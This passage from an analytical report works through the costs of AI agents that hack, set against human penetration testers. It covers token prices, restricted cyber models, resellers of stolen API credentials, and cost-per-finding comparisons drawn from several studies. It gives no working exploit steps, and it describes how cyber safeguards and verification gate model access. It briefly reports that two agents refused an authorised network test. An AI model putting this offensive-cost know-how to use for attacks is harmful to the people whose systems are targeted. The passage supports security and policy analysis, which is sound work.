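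According to Unit 42, many such resellers rely on stolen credentials, because they would lose money buying tokens at full price and selling them at a discount.

At those discounts, $10 worth of tokens would cost the buyer $4 to $6. The owner of the stolen account could still receive a bill for the full $10, and the provider would use just as much computing as for a paying customer. If the provider cancels the bill, the loss moves from the account's owner to the provider. An attacker who steals the access personally spends time and takes on risk instead of paying for the tokens.

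A low price of this kind may help explain why someone attacks, but it doesn't mean the attack takes few resources. An attacker who pays nothing for tokens also has little reason to choose the more efficient OpenCode, at $0.86, over the Cybench agent, at $9.87, unless the stolen account is likely to stop working soon.

### Bans and restricted models

Account bans raise the attacker's own costs, because the attacker loses unfinished work and has to find another way to access the model. Suppose, for illustration, that replacing an account takes $50 worth of time and money. If each account lasts for twenty exploits, bans add $2.50 to the cost of each exploit. If each account lasts for only one, bans add $50, which is several times the model bill in the 2024 studies. The published dollar figures don't include the cost of bans.

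Restrictions on the most capable models also raise the cost, though list prices don't show it. Anthropic charges the same for Mythos 5.1 as for Fable 5.1, but marks Mythos 5.1 as having limited availability. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that only about 40 organizations were getting access to Mythos Preview in April 2026. OpenAI gave more customers access to its cybersecurity tools, but reserved GPT-5.4-Cyber, which has fewer restrictions on security work, for those who passed its highest level of verification. A month later, OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) announced a limited preview of that model's successor.

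Even when a model is on general sale, an attacker who pays for it may not get its full capabilities. When Anthropic's safeguards flag a request to Fable 5.2 as a cybersecurity risk, a less capable model usually answers instead. Security teams can apply for fuller access. Anthropic's published cybersecurity scores are for Mythos 5.2, so combining them with Fable 5.2's price would give the cost of something ordinary customers can't buy.

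After Kassianik and colleagues' account passed OpenAI's verification check, two other models' results on the Cybench puzzles changed as well as GPT-5.6 Sol's. Its sister model Terra improved from 65.8% to 85.5%, but Luna fell from 79.5% to 72.6%, which suggests that something besides verification also affected the scores.

If an attacker can't get a restricted model, the restriction costs them whatever extra they spend by using the best available substitute. That might be very little for the Cybench puzzles, since DeepSeek v4 Flash, which anyone can download, solved 86.4% of them, almost matching Sol's 87.2% after verification. There may be no substitute for work that only the strongest models can do.

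## How do falling inference prices change the figures?

Running a trained model, called inference, keeps getting cheaper, so dollar-per-exploit figures go out of date, though it is hard to say by how much. At late-2026 list prices, the tokens behind the one-day study's figure of $8.80 per exploit would cost between $0.09 and $8.89, depending on the model. None of these prices measures what an exploit costs now.

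### Splitting up a change in cost

Four things can change the cost of a success:

cost per success = price per token × tokens per run ÷ success rate + human work per success

The price per token is an average over cached input, new input and output, so more caching can lower it even if list prices stay the same.

Suppose the price per token falls to a fifth, a newer agent uses three times as many tokens, and its success rate doubles from 40% to 80%. The model cost in the one-day study would become

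$8.80 × 1/5 × 3 ÷ 2 = $2.64

The cost has fallen by a factor of 3.3, not five. Without the higher success rate, it would be $5.28. Token use and success rates often rise together, because a model that reasons for longer writes more tokens and may succeed more often.

The cost of a task can also fall while the list price per token stays the same. OpenAI says it trained GPT-6 Astra to finish tasks in fewer tokens and with fewer retries. Astra's input price is $10 per million tokens, the same as GPT-4's in April 2024. OpenAI bases its efficiency claims on professional work and coding, so they may not apply to hacking.

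### The April 2024 run at current prices

An average run in the one-day study used 347,000 input tokens and 1,700 output tokens. The table applies late-2026 list prices from OpenAI and Anthropic to the same token counts and keeps the 40% success rate.

| Model | Price per million tokens, input / output | Cost of the run | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, April 2024 | $10 / $30 | $3.52 | $8.80 |
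| GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 | $3.56 | $8.89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | $2.84 | $7.11 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | $0.04 | $0.09 |

Leading models cost about as much per token as they did in 2024, while cheap ones cost about a hundredth of that. Caching would lower the cost further. If nine-tenths of the input came from the cache, which is plausible for a run of about 24 steps, the Astra run would cost $0.83 instead of $3.56.

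Nobody ran GPT-6 Luna on the fifteen flaws for this calculation, so dividing the study's $25 human cost by $0.09 does not establish that people are now 280 times as expensive as agents. Luna might need many more tokens than GPT-4 did, or fail more often. If it used three times the tokens and succeeded in 20% of runs, each success would cost $0.53. Astra might need fewer tokens and succeed more often; with half the tokens and a 90% success rate, it would cost $1.98 per success even without caching.

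Another problem with Fable 5.2's row is that Anthropic's safeguards pass many cybersecurity requests to a weaker model. Rerunning the old test with a 2026 model wouldn't give a reliable comparison either, because the flaws became public between 2017 and 2024 and the model was probably trained on write-ups of them.

### How fast a fixed capability gets cheaper

A better way to measure the trend is to track the lowest price of reaching a fixed level of performance. The research organization Epoch AI did this for six benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, programming and conversation. The price per token of matching an older model's score fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year. For GPT-4's score on a set of PhD-level science questions, it fell by a factor of 40 per year. GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023, and by December 2024 a small model called Phi 4 beat its score for $0.12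 per million.

The data behind these estimates run from April 2023 to March 2025, according to Epoch AI's review of its 2025 work. The steepest falls came in the last year of that period, and Epoch AI is unsure whether they will continue. The estimates also leave out how many tokens each model used, and reasoning models can be cheap per token but generate many tokens.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, multiplied token prices by the number of tokens each model used. They found that from April 2024 to late 2025, the price of a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year among the models that offered the best performance for their price. They attribute about a threefold yearly fall to better algorithms, and the rest to cheaper hardware and economic forces such as competition. To estimate the contribution from algorithms, they took the price trend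 for open-weight models and divided out the fall in hardware prices.

The rate of decline varied widely around their average. On the science questions, the price of achieving the highest scores fell by a factor of 31 a year, while the price of achieving the lowest fell by a factor of only 1.7. If exploits follow the same pattern, the cost of a difficult exploit that models have only just learned to write might fall very quickly, while an easy one would get cheaper slowly. The benchmark closest to hacking is a set of software repairs, with so little data that Gundlach and colleagues can't rule out the possibility that prices didn't fall at all.

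Erol and colleagues found that the expected cost of a correct answer to a hard mathematics problem roughly halved every few months between May 2024 and February 2025. Their measure uses the price of a human expert when that is lower than any model's, so part of the fall comes from models replacing people on particular problems.

Token prices within a market tier fall much more slowly. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) estimates that they halve every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier ones. The models in each tier also improve over time, which the price per token doesn't measure.

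| Estimate | What it prices | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | A token from a model that matches a fixed score | 9 to 900 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | All the tokens needed to reach a fixed score | 5 to 10 times |
| Du | A token from an economy or mid-tier model | 1.9 or 1.6 times |

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has compared model costs on hacking tasks, which none of these estimates cover. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* matches open-weight models with closed models of similar ability released four or five months earlier. On tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, compared with $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro.

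Within about five months, the price of similar performance fell by a factor of 2.5 in one case and 45 in the other, which is too wide a range to turn into a yearly rate. The tasks were ones that both models completed reliably, so the figures include no failed runs. AISI calculated the open-weight prices from the developers' price lists, even though it ran those models through other providers.

### Harder tasks use more tokens

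Spending on the most capable agents hasn't fallen in the same way. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running a benchmark stayed flat or rose over the same period, because newer models were larger and reasoned at greater length.

Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025) examquines what agents cost per hour of human work they replace. It uses a chart from METR, a nonprofit that measures how long a software task can take a human before a model fails at it half the time. At their most economical, the models on the chart cost between $0.40 and $40 an hour. They cost much more near the limit of their ability. OpenAI's o3 cost $350 an hour on tasks that take a human an hour and a half, compared with $120 an hour for a human engineer.

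Ord considers this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially as agents take on longer tasks. The evidence has weaknesses, several of which Ord points out. The chart covers few models, and METR had estimated the OpenAI prices from those of an older model, so the estimates may be several times too high. The method probably also overstates the hourly cost. A spending limit has to be high enough for the longest tasks that contribute to a model's score, but Ord divides it by the shorter task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

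Token use in hacking tests rises with the length of the task. AISI's *More compute, more capability* compares the fewest tokens any tested agent needed for a task with the time a skilled person would take. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions, and a week-long task billions. The fitted relationship implies that a task that takes a person ten times as long needs about five to ten times as many tokens, so the cost of running the agent rises no faster than the person's wages, at least on tasks that agents can finish.

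Larger budgets also matter more than they used to. In one set of tests, AISI gave agents up to 50 million tokens per run, roughly 140 times what the April 2024 run used. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that agents solved about 8% of the tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million. The runs cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. That average is nearly three times the 2024 figure of $3.52, despite two years of falling prices, because researchers now let agents work for far longer on harder problems.

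Newer models get further with the same number of tokens. AISI also tested seven models on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o (August 2024) completed an average of 1.7 steps, and Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) completed an average of 9.8. Raising the limit to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%.

So a task that agents could do in 2024 is probably much cheaper now, but the hardest task they can do now may cost more than the hardest one did then. Even the drop in cost has exceptions, because AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test set.

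### One browser bug, three prices

A recent series of tests suggests a much faster fall. Xint sells an AI system that finds vulnerabilities. Its researchers had seven generally available models look for a critical flaw in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Xint's *The falling cost of a hack* gives three results for 2026:

| Test | Model cost | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First attempt | $350 | Not found after 25 hours |
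| July | $43 | Found |
| September | $4.24 | Found in 13 minutes |

The first figure is the price of an attempt that didn't find the flaw, so the cost per success at that point might have been $500, $50,000, or infinite. Xint also gives two conflicting dates for this attempt, May and eight months before the September result, so a reader can't calculate a rate of decline from it.

The figure fell about tenfold in two months, from $43 to $4.24. That rate should not be expected to last, since a year of it would be a millionfold fall. A fall this steep is more likely when a task moves from the edge of models' abilities to well within them.

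The later model cost less because it finished in 13 minutes. Cheaper computing doesn't seem to be the main cause, since the failed search cost $14 an hour and the September search about $20. Some of the time saved may have come from processing tokens faster, but much of it probably came from a more direct search.

Xint says the flaw was not in the models' training data, but the testers already knew about it and could recognize the right answer when a model gave it. Someone searching V8 without that knowledge would also pay for searches that find nothing and for checking false alarms. The $4.24 is the cost for one of the seven models, and someone who didn't know which model to use might have to pay for several.

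Despite its title, the series gives the cost of finding a flaw. Turning that flaw into an attack on a browser would cost extra. Xint has a commercial interest in showing that ordinary attackers can now find serious flaws cheaply, since it sells protection against them. The September result may still be accurate. It is good evidence that a generally available model could find one serious browser flaw for a few dollars, but weak evidence about how fast the cost of hacking is falling.

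### Human work sets a floor

Cheaper tokens do nothing to the human part of the bill. Suppose each successful exploit in the one-day study needed ten minutes of human review. At $50 an hour that is $8.33, and a tenfold fall in the model's cost would change the total as follows:

$8.80 + $8.33 = $17.13 before, and $0.88 + $8.33 = $9.21 after

The model's cost falls by 90% and the total by 46%. Another tenfold fall would save only $0.79.

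| Model cost per success | Total with review | Human's $25 ÷ model cost alone | Human's $25 ÷ total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $8.80 | $17.13 | 2.8 | 1.5 |
| $0.88 | $9.21 | 28 | 2.7 |
| $0.09 | $8.42 | 284 | 3.0 |

As token prices fall, the agent's advantage grows without limit if only model cost is counted, but once the review is included it can never exceed three to one, even with free tokens. Some campaigns already cost little more than they would if tokens were free. Checking Fort's top FreeBSD findings, for example, would probably cost far more than the scans did, so cheaper tokens would hardly change the total.

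Raising the success rate can reduce the cost per success more than lowering the token price. If the reviewer spends ten minutes on every run, including failures, a 40% success rate means 25 minutes of review per success, and the total cost per success is $29.63. Halving the token price lowers it to $25.23. Doubling the success rate lowers it to $14.82, because it halves both the review time and the model cost per success.

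The cost floor can also fall, because an agent or a test program may take over some of the review, or a criminal may skip it. That saving comes from replacing or dropping human work, so a chart of token prices won't show when it will happen.

### The targets and the humans change too

Defenders also use cheap models, and they are finding flaws at a much higher rate. Epoch AI counted the high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities published by 21 large software organizations. The monthly record was about 490 before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, and the count reached around 2,500 in July 2026. More people looking for flaws may account for part of the rise.

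Once users install the patches, those flaws are no use to an attacker, and whatever is left may be harder to find. The cost per new flaw could then rise even while tokens get cheaper. A project published by Anthropic gives some numbers to work with. Researchers had GPT-5 search 2,849 smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency, in a simulation. It found two unknown flaws, with exploits worth $3,694 in total, for $3,476 in model costs:

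$3,476 ÷ 2 flaws = $1,738 per flaw

If the model cost fell tenfold, each flaw would cost $174, and the profit on the search would rise from $218 to about $3,350. But if cheap searches by other people had also made such flaws ten times rarer, each would cost $1,738 again. The July count can't show how close software is to that point, because a record number of disclosures means both that defenders are removing many flaws and that there were many left to remove.

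The same wave of patches can help attackers exploit one-day vulnerabilities. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) describes a patch as a roadmap to the flaw, and more disclosures give attackers more of these roadmaps. One-day exploits may therefore get cheaper while zero-days get more expensive, and a single "cost per exploit" would hide that difference.

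The human side of the comparison has also changed since 2024. Xint says its researchers produce a proof of concept in about 15 minutes by pasting one of the company's reports into a coding assistant. At $50 an hour, that time costs $12.50, half the $25 that Fang and colleagues allowed for an expert. The $12.50 excludes the cost of the coding assistant and of producing the report, which includes detailed steps for reproducing the flaw.

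Cheaper tokens lower costs for an expert who uses an AI assistant as well as for an agent. If someone reviews the agent's work for ten minutes and the expert spends 15 minutes with the assistant, the two costs differ mostly by five minutes of human time, or about $4.

### Dating and repricing a published figure

Updating an old figure requires the date of the runs, the exact model, the number of tokens of each kind, and the success rate. A total in dollars isn't enough, because cached input, new input and output have very different prices. In *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work*, Crosley describes an estimate of $12,500 for a 100-million-token run by Mythos Preview that mistakenly priced every token at the output rate of $125 per million. Crosley had used the figure in a title and later called it "a ceiling, not a bill". At the input rate of $25 per million, the same tokens would cost $2,500,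 and caching would reduce that further. AISI put the cost of a run of that length at about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6.

Prices can also rise. DeepSeek once listed V4-Pro at $0.435 per million new input tokens and $0.003625 per million cached ones. DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* later lists $0.66 and $0.022 at off-peak times, and twice as much at peak times. AISI's estimate for a 100-million-token run with V4-Pro was $1.19. If AISI used the earlier prices, nearly all of those tokens must have been cached, and the same run would now cost about $3.40 to $4.10 off-peak and $6.90 to $8.20 at peak. A repriced figure therefore needs the date of the price list. It also needs the service tier, because prices can differ between tiers. For example, Anthropic's fast mode for Fable 5.2 doubles the price of every input and output token.

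Adjusting an old figure by a general price trend is riskier than repricing its tokens. If prices fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, the $8.80 figure from April 2024 would drop to about 2 to 12 cents by December 2026. Epoch AI's range of 9 to 900 times a year would give anything from 2.5 cents down to about a hundred-thousandth of a cent. The trends come from exam questions and programming tests, and their uncertainty compounds over nearly three years.

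Repricing the tokens shows what the old model's runs would cost at new rates. Measuring what a new model would spend and how often it would succeed requires new runs, preferably on flaws disclosed after its training ended. The human hours need updating separately, at current wages and with current tools. A careful citation of the one-day study would give $8.80 per success at April 2024 list prices and state that the agent received the CVE description and that the figure excludes human work. It could add that the same tokens would cost $0.09 per success at GPT-6 Luna's late-2026 prices, assuming GPT-4's success rate.

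## Which human cost is the right comparison?

The right comparison depends on what the agent's user would otherwise spend. A company with its own security testers saves the cost of employing them, while a company that hires a consultancy saves the fee. A criminal may save only their own time. An hour of expert work in the United States costs about $60 in wages and up to $300 from a consultancy, so the choice between these two rates alone can change an agent's apparent cost advantage fivefold.

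A wage is usually the best human cost to use in a published comparison, but only when researchers multiply it by measured hours. In the most thorough test so far, professionals cost about $87 in wages per valid finding, and the best agent cost between $66 and $105.

### What an hour of expert work costs

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics put the median wage of information security analysts at $124,910 a year in May 2024, or about $60 an hour. Many of these analysts are defenders, and the bureau publishes no separate wage for penetration testers. For testers' pay, *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) cites data in which holders of a well-known hacking certificate earned $63,000 to $152,000 a year, or about $30 to $73 an hour.

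Those are wages before tax. Take-home pay is lower, but it matters mainly to the worker, for instance to someone weighing a job against crime. An employer pays more than the wage. Benefits and payroll taxes make up roughly 30% of what private US employers spend on staff, according to the bureau, so the full employment cost of a $60 hour is about

$60 ÷ 0.70 = $86

Testers also spend paid time on holidays, training and meetings. If a tester does hands-on work for 1,500 of the year's 2,080 paid hours, each hands-on hour costs the employer $119.

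A consultancy's fees have to cover all of that, plus its overheads, the weeks when nobody hires its staff, and a profit. *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* (Happe and Cito, 2025) reports that testing companies typically charge $100 to $300 an hour.

Study pay is set to persuade professionals to take part in an experiment. Lin and colleagues paid each participant a flat $2,000. For ten hours of work, that is $200 an hour, which is in the middle of the consultancy range.

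A company pays a bug bounty for a valid report however long the work took, and usually pays nothing for a flaw that someone else reported first. A hunter who spends 20 hours, most of them on dead ends, to earn a $1,000 bounty has made $50 an hour. A bounty is already a price per result, but it reflects the finding's value to the company rather than the cost of producing it.

Some comparisons don't fit any of these categories. FireCompass (2026), which sells hacking agents, announced that its agent had reached the top three on several leaderboards of the bounty platform HackerOne on a budget of $5,000 a month, "less than a junior pen tester's salary". A leaderboard position can't be converted into a number of findings, so these figures don't give a cost per finding.

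Fortune's *AI has made hacking cheap. That changes everything for business* (2026) reports a much larger gap. It puts the model cost in Wiz and Irregular's web-hacking tests at under $50 and the cost of having people do the same work at close to $100,000. At $60 an hour, $100,000 would pay for 1,667 hours, or nearly ten months of full-time work. A professional had already solved all ten websites, so the $100,000 probably isn't wages for the time the task takes. If the ten sites took a professional a 40-hour week, the wages would be $2,400, or about 50 times the model cost instead of 2,000 times.

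### One tester, twelve machines

Whether an agent is cheaper than a person can depend on the person's rate of pay. In *LLMs as Hackers*, Happe, Kaplan and Cito (2025) set up twelve Linux machines, each with one weakness that would let an ordinary user take full control. A penetration tester with seven years' experience had an hour, about five minutes per machine, and succeeded on nine. One of the nine was easier than intended because the tester recognized a password from an earlier machine.

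Happe and colleagues valued an hour of human work at $53, an average wage from the job site Indeed, and at $159, a billing rate of three times that wage. They priced the agent's tokens at July 2025 rates. GPT-4-Turbo broke into eight machines in each of two setups, one where it kept a short summary of what it had learned and one where it reread a long history of commands and their results.

| | Cost of all twelve attempts | Machines broken into | Cost per success |
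|---|---|---|---|
| Tester at a wage | $53 | 9 | $5.89 |
| Tester at a billing rate | $159 | 9 | $17.67 |
| GPT-4-Turbo with a summary | $12.32 | 8 | $1.54 |
| GPT-4-Turbo with a long history | $91.44 | 8 | $11.43 |

With a summary, GPT-4-Turbo was cheaper than the tester at either rate. With a long history, it was cheaper than hiring a consultant but nearly twice as expensive as paying the tester's wage. Happe and colleagues conclude that this setup would make sense only for a company that has no testers of its own. Even at full employment cost, which is about $76 an hour for a $53 wage, the tester costs $8.41 per success, less than GPT-4-Turbo's $11.43.

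The human figures include the tester's three failures because the hour of pay covers all twelve machines. The 2024 studies had no figure for the human success rate.

The comparison still rests on one person and one run of each version of the agent. The $159 hourly rate is also somewhat artificial, since a consultancy is unlikely to sell a single hour. Lin and colleagues say most penetration tests last one to two weeks, and a 40-hour week at that rate would cost $6,360. A client with a small job might therefore save much more by using an agent than the hourly rate suggests, if someone on its staff can run the agent and understand the results.

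Happe and colleagues also tested the agent with a one-line hint from a person for each machine, such as that the administrator might be reusing a password. With the summary setup, it then broke into ten machines for $7.86, or $0.79 each. That figure excludes the time of the person giving the hints. If each hint took a minute, the twelve hints would add $10.60 at $53 an hour, raising the cost per success to $1.85. The agent broke into more machines with hints than it did alone, but each would have cost more once the person's time was counted.

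### An account for $17.47

In their other study, Happe and Cito put an agent inside a simulated corporate network that security professionals use for training. OpenAI's o1 planned the attack and GPT-4o carried it out. The agent took over at least one user account in each of six two-hour runs. Happe and Cito report an average cost of $17.47 per compromised account and say this compares favorably with human testers, who cost $53 an hour in wages or $100 to $300 in fees.

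The $17.47 is an average of six averages. Happe and Cito calculated a cost per account for each run and then took the mean, so a $35.68 run that compromised one account counts as much as an $18.30 run that compromised three. Adding up all six runs gives a lower figure:

$138.93 ÷ 11 compromised accounts = $12.63

But some runs compromised the same accounts as others. There were only five different ones, at $27.79 each.

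None of these figures can be compared directly with an hourly rate, because Happe and Cito didn't time a person on the same network. But each can be converted into a break-even time per account, and the agent is cheaper if a tester needs longer than that. At $53 an hour, $17.47 pays for about 20 minutes of work, $12.63 for 14 minutes and $27.79 for 31 minutes. At consultancy rates, $17.47 pays for between three and a half and ten and a half minutes. A tester may well need longer, but that is a guess, because the agent's runs don't measure how fast a tester works.

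On average, each run also ended with 6.5 leads that the agent hadn't followed up, such as a known weakness or a scrambled password it hadn't cracked. These leads would save some time for a professional who took over, so charging the whole bill to the compromised accounts slightly overstates their cost.

According to LLM Pentest Papers, a site that summarizes research in this area, a run with DeepSeek-V3 cost $0.26 in a revised version of the study, about a ninetieth of the $23.28 for o1 and GPT-4o. But models of DeepSeek-V3's type compromised an average of 0.33 accounts per run, compared with 1.83 for o1 and GPT-4o. If that average holds for DeepSeek-V3, each compromised account cost about $0.79, about a sixteenth of the cost with o1 and GPT-4o.

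The agent's figures in this comparison are already out of date. netidee (2026), an Austrian internet funding program, reports that a newer version of the agent, using Gemini 3 Flash, reliably takes control of one or two of the network's three domains for less than two euros, which is less than the wage for three minutes' work. A domain is a whole group of accounts and machines, so controlling one gives an attacker more than a single account does.

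### Ten professionals on a live network

Lin and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, measured what people could do by having ten professionals look for vulnerabilities in a large university's computer science network, which had about 8,000 machines in daily use. They gave the same task to six existing agents and to ARTEMIS, a scaffold they built. In ARTEMIS, a supervising agent gives tasks to subagents, and a separate module tries to reproduce each finding before submitting it.

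ARTEMIS was tested in two versions. The first used GPT-5 throughout. The second, a mixed-model version, switched between several Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models as supervisor and used Claude Sonnet 4 for the subagents. All of these models are now well behind the best.

The GPT-5 version of ARTEMIS cost $291.47 over 16 hours, or $18.21 an hour. The mixed-model version cost $944.07, or $59 an hour. For people, Lin and colleagues used an average salary of $125,034 from Indeed, which comes to $60 an hour. The mixed-model version placed second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals, at about the same hourly cost as a professional. The $18 version placed seventh. A reader of the abstract could easily conclude that the $18 version came second, because the abstract reports that ARTEMIS placed second and that "certain ARTEMIS variants" cost $18 an hour.

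An hourly rate doesn't show which was the better value because it leaves out what each hour produced. Calculating a cost per valid finding takes a few assumptions. Both versions ran for 16 hours, but Lin and colleagues scored only the first ten, to match the professionals' time. If spending was even throughout the run, those ten hours cost $182 for the GPT-5 version and $590 for the mixed-model version. The low end of each range below uses that amount, and the high end uses the full bill.

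The professionals had made 69 valid findings between them, counting a flaw again each time another person found it. Assuming that each worked ten hours, their wages come to

10 people × 10 hours × $60 = $6,000, and $6,000 ÷ 69 = $87

| | GPT-5 version | Mixed-model version | Professionals at $60 an hour | Professionals at $2,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | $182–$291 | $590–$944 | $6,000 | $20,000 |
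| Valid findings | 6 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 69 of 71 | 69 of 71 |
| Cost per valid finding | $30–$49 | $66–$105 | $87 | $290 |
| Critical findings | 2 | 5 | 26 or 27 | 26 or 27 |
| Cost per critical finding | $91–$146 | $118–$189 | $222–$231 | $741–$769 |

By the hour, the GPT-5 version looks 3.3 times cheaper than a professional. Per valid finding, it is 1.8 to 2.9 times cheaper, while the mixed-model version costs between 25% less and 21% more than a professional at the $60 wage. Against the flat fee, the mixed-model version is 2.8 to 4.4 times cheaper. Its two results differ only because the flat fee puts a different price on a professional's hour.

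An agent's hour is also an arbitrary unit. ARTEMIS ran up to eight subagents at once and averaged nearly three. If twice as many subagents could do the same work in half the time, the hourly rate would double and the cost per finding would stay the same. Lin and colleagues multiply the hourly rate up to a year to get $37,876, which is even more misleading because an agent that spent a year on one network would presumably run out of things to find.

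The ten-hour figure for the professionals is approximate. Lin and colleagues asked them for at least ten hours, but later describe ten hours as the maximum active time and report that active time varied significantly. One participant also did a lot of reconnaissance before the official start.

### What counts as a finding

These are costs per valid finding, a broader category than exploits. Participants got credit for confirming a vulnerability without exploiting it, though they scored lower than if they had exploited it. The findings range from outdated encryption settings to default passwords that gave administrator access.

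Severity changes the comparison between the two agents. Lin and colleagues write that the GPT-5 version found a similar number of vulnerabilities for about a quarter of the mixed-model version's cost. It cost closer to a third as much, and although each version submitted eleven reports, fewer of the GPT-5 version's were valid. The GPT-5 version cost a little less than half as much as the mixed-model version per valid finding, and about three-quarters as much per critical finding.

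The professionals' costs vary just as widely. At $600 in wages each, two of them cost $46 per valid finding and two cost $200. The highest scorer was one of the two cheapest by this measure, with 13 valid findings, but only one was critical. At $600 per critical finding, the same person was among the three most expensive. The scoring system rewarded technical difficulty, which a client might care about less than severity and a criminal might not care about at all.

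The ten professionals found 49 distinct vulnerabilities, which cost $122 each in wages or $408 each at the flat fee. Comparing those figures with one run of ARTEMIS would be unfair, because ten runs would also produce duplicates, and nobody has measured how many.

Agents and people also found different flaws. Eight of the ten professionals found a way to control a Windows machine through a web page, which ARTEMIS missed because it struggled with graphical interfaces. ARTEMIS broke into an old server that none of the professionals got into. Their browsers refused to load its outdated login page, while ARTEMIS used a command-line tool. The average cost per finding for either agents or people doesn't help a buyer who needs to find a flaw that only the other group found.

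Each version was run only once, so the averages are uncertain. If findings arrive more or less at random, nine in one run is compatible with a long-run average of about 4 to 17. Based on the cost of the first ten hours, that is $35 to $143 per finding for the mixed-model version. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is too small for statistical tests.

### False reports, monitors and tools

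Someone has to check every report, including the invalid ones. Five of the GPT-5 version's eleven reports were invalid (four false and one duplicate), compared with two of the professionals' 71. The table shows how the lower estimates change if checking each report takes 30 minutes at $60 an hour.

| | Before checking | Checking per valid finding | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 version | $30 | $55 | $85 |
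| Mixed-model version | $66 | $37 | $102 |
| Professionals at $60 an hour | $87 | $31 | $118 |

The GPT-5 version's advantage over the professionals falls from 2.9 times to 1.4 times. Its false reports included a claim to have logged in with a default password, when the server had only sent it back to the login page.

Lin and colleagues also had a computer science student from their team watching the agents at all times, ready to stop them, while a member of the university's IT staff watched the network. Paying one monitor an assumed $20 an hour for ten hours adds $200, which raises the cost of the mixed-model version from $66 to $88 per valid finding, about the same as the professionals' wages. A university has good reason to pay for monitoring when it runs an experimental agent on machines that people depend on. A criminal would have less reason, and a company might stop once it trusted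 the agent.

The agents' costs also leave out the agents that found nothing. Claude Code and a hacking agent called MAPTA refused the task, and a third agent, Incalmo, stalled early on. Lin and colleagues report costs only for ARTEMIS, so the figures apply to someone who already knows which scaffold works. The figures also exclude the cost of building ARTEMIS, although it is now free to download.

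A human tester's wage covers the hours spent on dead ends but not the tools. Leaving out tools makes little difference in this test, because the professionals and the agents used the same kind of rented machine and much of the software was free. It might matter more elsewhere, since a tester with $5,000 a year of software licenses and 1,000 hours of hands-on work costs another $5 an hour. A consultancy's fee normally includes the cost of tools, so adding it to a billing rate would count it twice.

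The test was also easier than a real attack because the IT staff knew about it and approved actions they would otherwise have blocked. A criminal would have to spend time avoiding detection, with or without an AI agent, and the test doesn't show which kind of attacker this would hinder more.

### What a criminal's hour is worth

A US professional's wage could be far above or far below the cost of a criminal's labor. Many attackers live in countries where skilled work pays much less, and some are teenagers or hobbyists with no well-paid alternative. But a criminal who hires an expert may have to pay extra for the risk of arrest, and a specialist who can write a reliable browser exploit has well-paid legal options.

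One way around this is to calculate a break-even wage, the hourly cost at which a person and an agent are equally expensive. In the ARTEMIS test, the professionals took 100 hours to make 69 valid findings, or 1.45 hours each:

$30 ÷ 1.45 hours = $21 an hour, and $49 ÷ 1.45 hours = $34 an hour

The GPT-5 version is cheaper than a person with a professional's skills whose time costs more than $21 to $34 an hour. For the mixed-model version, the threshold is $45 to $72. A skilled criminal who values their time at $15 an hour would spend $22 worth of it per finding, so neither version would save them money. At $150 an hour, the same finding would take $217 worth of time, and both versions would be much cheaper.

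A low wage also makes the human work that supports an agent cheaper. The PaperCut operator's 49 hours cost $2,450 at $50 an hour and $735 at $15. If an agent needs an hour of supervision for a job that would take a person three hours, the wage affects the cost comparison only through the two hours saved.

These wage comparisons assume that the criminal could do the work without the agent. Someone who lacks the skill would have to find an expert, pay them, and trust them not to cheat or talk to the police. For that person, the agent's main benefit is making the attack possible, which no wage comparison measures.

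### The case for using wages anyway

Wages are still the best common measure for published comparisons. Government statisticians collect them consistently by occupation, so anyone can look up the figure, repeat the calculation and update it in later years. The alternatives are harder to check. The top of Happe and Cito's range of consultancy fees is three times the bottom, a bounty depends on one company's budget, and criminals don't publish their pay.

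Official figures are also less arbitrary than those from a job site. In 2025, Happe and colleagues used a rate of $53 an hour for US penetration testers and Lin and colleagues used $60, though both took their figures from Indeed. At $53 an hour, the professionals in the ARTEMIS test would have cost $77 per valid finding instead of $87.

For employers and clients, the wage is also a conservative comparison because it is the least they could plausibly pay for an hour of the same person's work. An agent that costs less than the wage for the same results will also cost less than full employment or a consultancy. But an agent can cost less than the billing rate and not less than the wage, as GPT-4-Turbo did in its long-history setup.

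## Which comparisons with human wages survive?

Agents are cheaper than people at solving preset hacking challenges, and would still be cheaper if each success took an extra hour of human work. They are probably also cheaper at exploiting a flaw that someone has described to them, but a few extra minutes of human work per success would erase that advantage. On a live network, agents and professionals cost about the same in the one test that measured both. The main studies on finding unknown flaws and writing difficult exploits report what the agent costs but don't measure how long a person would take.

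### How much slack the 2024 studies have

Break-even time is the amount of human work that costs as much as one success by the agent:

break-even time = agent's cost per success ÷ hourly wage

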